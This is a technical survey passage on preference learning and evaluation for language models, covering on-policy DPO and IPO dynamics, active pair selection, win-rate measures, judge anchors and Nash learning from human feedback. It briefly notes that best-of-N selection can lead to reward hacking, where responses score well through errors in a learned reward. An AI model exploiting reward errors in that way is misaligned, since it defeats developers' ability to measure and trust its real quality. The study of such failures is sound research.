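Another remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses after each round of training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that this can require far fewer comparisons, because each batch moves the policy closer to the target and so makes the responses in the next batch more relevant.

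The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- the Bradley–Terry model holds, and annotators are available in every round;
- each policy's log-ratio to the reference is a weighted sum of known features, up to a constant for each prompt, and some such policy is the RLHF optimum;
- those features vary enough among the target policy's responses;
- the true rewards are bounded.

Let $R$ be an upper bound on the size of the target's weights, and let $C$ measure how poorly a policy within distance $R$ of the target may cover the target. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in the weights, a method that only uses responses from the initial policy needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. A method that samples from the current policy needs about $\log(R/\varepsilon)$ batches, each with on the order of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C$ comparisons, whichever is larger. With $C=1{,}000$,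 $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants and smaller factors, the first method needs 100,000 comparisons and the second needs four batches of 2,500, or 10,000 in total.

However, the required batch size includes a factor of about 2,800 and grows with the number of features. The first batch must also be large enough to overcome the initial policy's poor coverage, and $C$ can grow exponentially with $R$. The theorem explains why current-policy sampling can help, but doesn't predict how many comparisons a language model needs. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, DPO with current-policy sampling did better than offline DPO and improved steadily from round to round. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also proves that online DPO converges in a simplified model, and derives conditions under which a training step raises or lowers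 a response's probability.

If the Bradley–Terry model fails, repeated sampling can prevent the policy from settling at all. Chen and colleagues analyse repeated rounds of IPO in which a fraction $\lambda$ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to connectivity.) The reference is a mixture that gives weight $\alpha$ to the current policy and the rest to a fixed reference. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each preference has probability $\tfrac12+a$, and the fixed source and reference are uniform. The policy then oscillates if

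$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

In the 0.7 cycle, with a fixed reference and all responses drawn from the current policy, the policy oscillates when $\beta$ is below about 0.115. Drawing half the responses from the fixed source lowers this threshold to about 0.058. A separate theorem guarantees convergence for any preferences when $\beta$ is large enough and the reference does not follow the policy too closely. For this cycle with a fixed reference, the theorem guarantees convergence when $\beta$ is above about 0.173.

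Updating the reference in every round can leave the policy producing only the top response, even when preferences have a clear order. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens under strongly transitive preferences if the new reference is always the latest policy ($\alpha=1$). Kim and colleagues warn of the same effect for methods trained on rewards, because repeating the update $K$ times is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $K$. In the running example with $\beta=1$, the probability of A is 37 per cent after one round and 97 per cent after ten.

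Chen and colleagues simulated these dynamics with preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates responses on several attributes. As $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ increased, policies oscillated more when preferences were cyclic and became more concentrated when they were ordered. The simulations confirm the dynamics but don't show how common cycles are, because the researchers chose the attribute for each pair at random, which can create cycles that no annotator expressed. The policies were also distributions over four responses rather than language models.

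### Choosing pairs for the information they provide

A collector can also choose the pairs whose labels would be most informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one label gives Fisher information $\eta(1-\eta)$ about the score difference, where $\eta$ is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.05 when one response wins 95 per cent of the time. A common form of active learning therefore requests labels for the pairs about which the current model is most uncertain. Unlike connectivity, which depends only on the pairs and the class of score functions, this rule depends on the model's current estimates.

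Kim and colleagues instead choose a sampling distribution before training. They use a G-optimal design, which minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response's score relative to the average score for its prompt. In each of two rounds, half the samples come from this design and half from the current policy. For $d$ features and a small enough $\varepsilon$, the method needs on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. This error is measured along the directions in which the target policy's responses vary.

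This guarantee does not depend on the initial policy's coverage, but it still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, known features and bounded rewards. The collector must also compute a design for every prompt and be able to show annotators any response the design selects, which is feasible for a short list of candidates but not for all possible texts. In addition, a language model's features change when developers train the whole network.

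Selecting uncertain pairs also makes it harder to discover that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Suppose a collector has compared A with B and B with C in the 0.7 cycle. The fitted model predicts that A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.7, and A beats C with probability 0.84. A rule that selects the least certain pair will keep choosing A–B or B–C, although only comparing C with A could reveal the cycle. Choosing some pairs at random would protect against this.

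## The case for judging a trained model by win rate

A trained policy writes its own responses, and the stored comparisons may include few that resemble them. A developer therefore has to evaluate what the policy produces to find out whether training worked. Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only kind of evaluation that comparison data justify.

### Two requirements and the measure they imply

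Suppose a model answers prompt $x$ with $y$, and a chosen opponent, called the anchor, answers with $y'$. Zhang and Ranganath require an evaluation to agree with annotators on a single pair of responses, so the model's grade must rise with the probability $\eta(x,y,y')$ that annotators prefer the model's response. They also require the overall grade to be an average weighted by how often the prompts, the model's responses and the anchor's responses occur.

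The grade for a single pair must then be some increasing function $h$ of $\eta$, and the overall grade of a policy $\pi$ against an anchor $\rho$ must be

$$W_h(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\rho}\big[h(\eta(x,y,y'))\big].$$

When $h(\eta)=\eta$, this is the ordinary win rate. In the running example, where the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the RLHF optimum for $\beta=1$ beats the reference 56.1 per cent of the time. A policy that always produced A would win 66.9 per cent of the time. Ranking accuracy on stored pairs does not meet the averaging requirement, because it ignores how often the model produces either response.

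Win rate, unlike average reward, has a clear meaning even when no scores fit the preferences. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) makes this point for policies that draw several responses and return the best one. Logged comparisons determine such a policy's win rate without the Bradley–Terry model, as long as they reveal the preference probabilities for the pairs of responses that the policy and its opponent can produce.

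### What the averaging requirement assumes

The theorem follows quickly from the two requirements, so the argument depends on whether one accepts them. The requirements also don't determine $h$, and the choice of $h$ can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a steady model beats the anchor with probability 0.6 on every prompt, while an uneven model beats it with probability 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the other half.

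| $h(\eta)$ | Steady model | Uneven model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta$ | 0.600 | 0.595 | Steady |
| $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 0.405 | 1.604 | Uneven |
| $\log\eta$ | −0.511 | −0.810 | Steady |

The log-odds give a large reward for near-certain wins, while the plain logarithm gives a large penalty for near-certain losses. The theorem therefore leaves a family of measures that can rank the same two models differently. The ΨPO objective of Azar and colleagues is the same measure with $\Psi$ in place of $h$ and a KL penalty added. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, setting $\Psi$ to the log-odds gives RLHF's objective.

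Averaging also lets frequent small gains outweigh a rare disaster. Suppose a model wins 61 per cent of the time on 99 per cent of prompts, but loses every time on the remaining 1 per cent, where users describe medical emergencies. Its win rate is 60.4 per cent, so it ranks above a model that wins 60 per cent of the time on every prompt. An evaluator who rejects this ranking must either choose an $h$ that falls steeply near zero or stop weighting prompts by frequency.

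An average win rate also doesn't reward variety. Against a fixed anchor, no mixture of responses can do better than the best single response, so a model asked for jokes gets the highest possible win rate by telling its best joke every time. Someone who wants the policy to match a preference density, as Dumoulin and colleagues do, would count that as a failure.

The requirement about single pairs is easier to accept, but it takes the pooled preference as the standard. In the earlier example about college applicants, an answer that leaves out the grant information wins 80 per cent of comparisons, even though including it would raise the average benefit.

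### The choice of opponent

Even if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the choice of anchor can change which of two models has the higher win rate. Suppose one model always produces B, while another produces A 68 per cent of the time and C otherwise. Against an anchor that always produces C, the first model wins 70.0 per cent of the time and the second 68.9. Against an anchor that always produces A, the figures are 40.0 and 41.1. This cannot happen when $h$ is the log-odds, because changing the anchor then shifts both models' grades by the same amount.

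Zhang and Ranganath answer that under the Bradley–Terry model, every choice of $h$ and anchor leads to the same best policy. A response with a higher score is more likely to beat any given opponent, so the best policy always produces the response with the highest score. The same argument applies to any model in which the better response does better against every opponent, including Thurstone's.

This answer covers the best policy when any policy is allowed. It doesn't help rank two imperfect models, as the example shows. It also doesn't apply once the objective includes a KL penalty, because the choice of $h$ then affects how far the policy moves from the reference.

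If preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, even the best policy can depend on the anchor. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. Then C has the highest win rate against A, B has the highest against C, and A has the highest against B. A developer who trained each new version to beat the last could report a 70 per cent win rate three times in a row and end up with the original model.

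*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such effects in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares every model with one fixed baseline. In each of four groups of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on between 4.0 and 8.5 per cent of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on between 21 and 23 per cent. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models were of similar quality. Part of the inconsistency came from a bias towards responses in a particular position.

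When GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were averaged over all instructions and both orders, the 20 models tested formed no cycles. The ranking still changed with the baseline, for instance between Llama-3-70B and Claude-3-Opus. This change isn't evidence of cyclic preferences, because a ranking by win rate can change with the baseline even when the Bradley–Terry model holds for every prompt.

Their remedy is to compare every model with every other in a round robin, then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent on Spearman's measure and from 82.1 to 86.3 per cent on Kendall's. The method is still close to using a win rate, because when every pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank models by their average win rate. The anchor is in effect a mixture of all the other models. Adding a 20th model to a leaderboard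 with a full round robin requires comparing it with 19 opponents. A scheme from Xu and colleagues, which picks opponents close to the new model's estimated strength, needs about five.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of a single anchor matters. They compared 22 models in all 231 pairings on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, then checked how well the results against each anchor alone reproduced the full ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. The ranking it produced had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the full one, which means that about 5 of the 231 pairs were ordered differently from the full ranking. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model, with a correlation of 0.818, or about 21 pairs ordered differently.

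A very strong anchor wastes judgements. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compare. A prompt helps to separate two models only if they get different verdicts against the anchor. This happened 45 per cent of the time with o3 and 61 per cent with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor. Detecting that one model wins 55 per cent of such prompts takes about 617 of them, or roughly 1,000 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,370 with o3, and the benchmark has only 750.

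A good anchor can recover the judge's ranking, but that ranking may differ from people's. No anchor's ranking had a correlation above 0.581 with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, so at least a fifth of the model pairs were in a different order. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mid-ranked anchor for leaderboards and advise against relying on an anchor when there are three models or fewer. They recommend comparing directly with a natural baseline where one exists. For a newly trained policy, the reference policy is often such a baseline.

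### Winning without being good

A win rate doesn't show whether either response is good. Suppose a judge ranks responses without error or ties, and a model draws $N$ responses and returns the best. That response beats a fresh one from the same model with probability $N/(N+1)$, because each of the $N+1$ draws is equally likely to be the best. The win rate is therefore 80 per cent for $N=4$ and 94 per cent for $N=16$, however good or bad the model is.

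Win rate is more informative against a strong opponent, but theoretical guarantees then require a link between the opponent and the reference policy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) extends its guarantees for best-of-N to an arbitrary opponent, such as GPT-4, by bounding the density ratio between the two. Best-of-N can still lead to reward hacking, in which the selected response scores well because of errors in the learned reward.

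Win rate can be defended on this point because comparisons contain only relative judgements. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem covers evaluations that respect the comparison data, and none of these could reveal that both responses are false or dangerous. Developers who want to detect such cases need other evidence, such as tests of factual accuracy, and the theorem is no reason to leave it out.

### Two properties of a training objective

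Zhang and Ranganath also use win rate to classify training methods. They ask whether improving a method's objective always improves win rate, and whether the policy that optimises the objective has the best possible win rate. An objective that is itself a win rate has both properties. If it includes a KL penalty, both properties hold for the win rate minus the penalty, since a policy can improve such an objective just by moving back towards its reference policy.

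DPO lacks the first of these properties, because its loss depends on probability ratios within stored pairs, while win rate depends on how often the policy produces each response. Suppose 90 per cent of the comparisons in the running example are between A and B, and the rest are between B and C. Training starts at the reference policy, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Moving 0.1 from B to C, the worst response, changes these to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

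- A's probability has not changed and B's has fallen by a third, so their ratio to the reference now favours A by 1.5 to 1, exactly matching the annotators' odds. This lowers the loss by 0.018 nats.
- The policy now fits the comparisons of B with C worse than before, but they are rare, so this raises the loss by only 0.016 nats.
- The DPO loss has therefore fallen by 0.002 nats, while the win rate against the original policy has fallen from 50 to 48 per cent.

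A smaller KL penalty doesn't offset the decline in win rate, because the new policy is also further from the reference. If training continued to the exact minimum of the loss, DPO would reach the RLHF optimum, which has a win rate of 56.1 per cent, since the Bradley–Terry model holds here and the comparisons connect all three responses. The example shows that a falling loss before that point is not evidence that the policy is improving.

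Maximum likelihood on preferred responses, which trains the model to imitate the winners and ignores the losers, has neither property. Suppose a model produces two responses equally often, annotators prefer one of them with probability 0.9, and the developer draws both responses in each pair independently. Half the pairs contain the same response twice, so the better response makes up $0.25+0.45$, or 70 per cent, of the winners, and a model that imitates them perfectly produces it that often. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem gives this model a win rate of only 0.58 against the original, although always producing the better response would give 0.70.

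The general calculation is short. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats a random response from the original model $\pi_0$. The winners have the distribution $2\pi_0(y)\,p(y)$, and the average of $p$ under $\pi_0$ is one half, so the imitator's win rate is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[p(y)^2\big] = \tfrac12 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}\big(p(y)\big).$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.7 or 0.3, its variance is 0.04, and the formula gives a win rate of 0.58. The win rate cannot exceed two thirds, which is the value when a perfect judge chooses the better of two draws.

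Raising the likelihood of the winning responses can also make the model worse. A policy that produces the better response 90 per cent of the time has a win rate of 0.66. Moving it to 70 per cent raises that likelihood but lowers the win rate to 0.58. Repeating the procedure with fresh comparisons does help, bringing the better response to about 87 per cent after a second round and 96 per cent after a third.

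### Training loss, ranking accuracy and win rate in practice

The two properties describe objectives, and training may not get close to an objective's optimum. Zhang and Ranganath tested this with Pythia-2.8b, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two preference datasets. They measured win rates with a trained preference model, treating its outputs as the true preferences. RLHF fell short of the win rate that theory predicts for its optimum. How well training had minimised the loss predicted a model's win rate better than the choice of objective did. An objective with both properties may therefore have little practical advantage if it is hard to optimise.

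The experiments used only 100 test prompts. If each prompt counts as one win or loss, a win rate near 60 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The judge's accuracy was 68.8 per cent, so people may not prefer the model's outputs as often as the judge does. It is also unclear whether much larger models would have similar optimisation difficulties.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), a group that included Zhang and Ranganath, had already found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that loss and win rate do not always improve together. They measured ranking accuracy, defined as how often a policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. Contextual preference accuracy, as applied to DPO, instead compares the two responses by the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's.

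Most of the preference-trained models tested scored below 60 per cent. On one validation set, four models scored 40 to 42 per cent, or 53 to 54 per cent after a correction for length. The correction matters because preferred responses tend to be longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities. If training had reached its exact optimum, the typical uncorrected score would have been between 93 and 99 per cent, depending on the model.

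The policy that training starts from explains much of the gap. If this reference policy makes the losing response $e^c$ times as probable as the winner, DPO corrects the order only once the loss on that pair falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss has to fall from its initial 0.693 to 0.31 if $c$ is 10, and to 0.007 if $c$ is 50. A Pythia model trained with DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs it originally ranked wrongly when its validation loss was at its lowest.

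They then tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. A GPT-4 judge compared 500 of the model's responses with a baseline's. Both measures rose at first, but as the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate declined. The test loss was still falling, so a developer who watched only that loss would have kept training as win rate fell.

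The argument about DPO's first missing property allows this behaviour but doesn't identify its cause. Chen, Malladi and colleagues suspect that widening the gap between stored responses eventually damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. In a second experiment, they varied the reference policy's influence on the loss, and the two measures moved together more closely when that influence was stronger. Both experiments used one model size and one dataset, with prompts from the training data.

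### When the opponent also learns

Instead of choosing an anchor, a developer can look for a policy that does well against every opponent. For a given prompt, this means solving

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[\eta(x,y,y')\big].$$

This is a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. In the 0.7 cycle, the solution produces A, B and C each a third of the time and wins exactly half the time against any opponent. In Xing's example, the solution always produces A, which beats each of the other two responses more than half the time, although B would have the highest win rate against a uniform anchor.

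A less regular cycle shows that the equilibrium does not simply favour responses with high average win rates. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.7, and C beats A with probability 0.8. The equilibrium produces A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A appears twice as often as C, although A wins only 40 per cent of its comparisons with the other two responses and C wins 55 per cent. C's average is high mainly because it usually beats A, but it usually loses to B, the most common response in the equilibrium.

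The idea predates its use on language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the solution as a von Neumann winner and cites earlier work that reduced the search for one to a multi-agent reinforcement learning problem. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adapted the idea to language models by adding a KL penalty, and proved that the resulting equilibrium exists and is unique. Its algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the initial policy. When the algorithm can adjust each response's probability separately, the final policy converges to the equilibrium without averaging over earlier versions.

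Learning the opponent removes the need to choose an anchor, but we still have to choose $h$. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu et al., 2025) replaces $\eta$ in the game with $\Psi(\eta)$ and examines which functions $\Psi$ preserve majority preferences. Assuming no two responses tie, the game always selects a response that beats every other by majority, when one exists, if and only if $\Psi(t) < \Psi(1/2)$ for every $t < 1/2$ and $\Psi(t) \geq \Psi(1/2)$ for every $t > 1/2$.

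A stronger requirement concerns the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside the group. For a continuous $\Psi$, the game always stays within this set exactly when

$$\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t) = 2\,\Psi(1/2)$$

for every $t$, and $\Psi(t)$ is again below $\Psi(1/2)$ for every $t$ under one half. The identity and the log-odds satisfy this condition, but the plain logarithm does not, and the consequences can be severe. Suppose B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, each with probability 0.9, and A loses to all three with probability 0.49. With the logarithm, always producing A guarantees an average of $\log 0.49$, or −0.71. An opponent that mixes B, C and D equally holds each of those responses to −1.03, because the logarithm penalises their heavy losses so much. The game's solution is therefore A, the only response that loses to every other. With the identity,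 the solution is an equal mixture of B, C and D. This is a reason to restrict $h$ that Zhang and Ranganath's two requirements do not provide.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth, learnable function of the pairwise preferences guarantees that the game has a unique equilibrium equal to a target distribution, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Someone who wants the policy to reflect how common each preference is in a population therefore needs another method.

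The equilibrium's guarantee is also modest. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that it secures a win rate of one half against any other model that returns a single response. In a majority cycle between three groups of users, a model that showed all three responses would include everyone's favourite, which no single response can do. Still, a win rate of one half against *every* permitted opponent is more informative than a high win rate against one anchor. Gölz and colleagues also use this guarantee to prove a bound on the utility lost under Nash learning, which holds even when the developer limits the distance from the reference by measures other than KL divergence.

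Without a KL penalty, Nash learning and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The advantage of Nash learning therefore depends on how far real preferences depart from that model. The departures Xing measured between chatbots were small, and nobody has measured them well for individual responses.

Training both sides also makes optimisation harder. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a simple form of self-play equivalent to an online version of IPO. It proves that the final policy converges with high probability, but its analysis also suggests that training may be unstable. To address this, it proposes Nash Prox, which solves a sequence of easier games, each keeping the policy close to the previous game's result.
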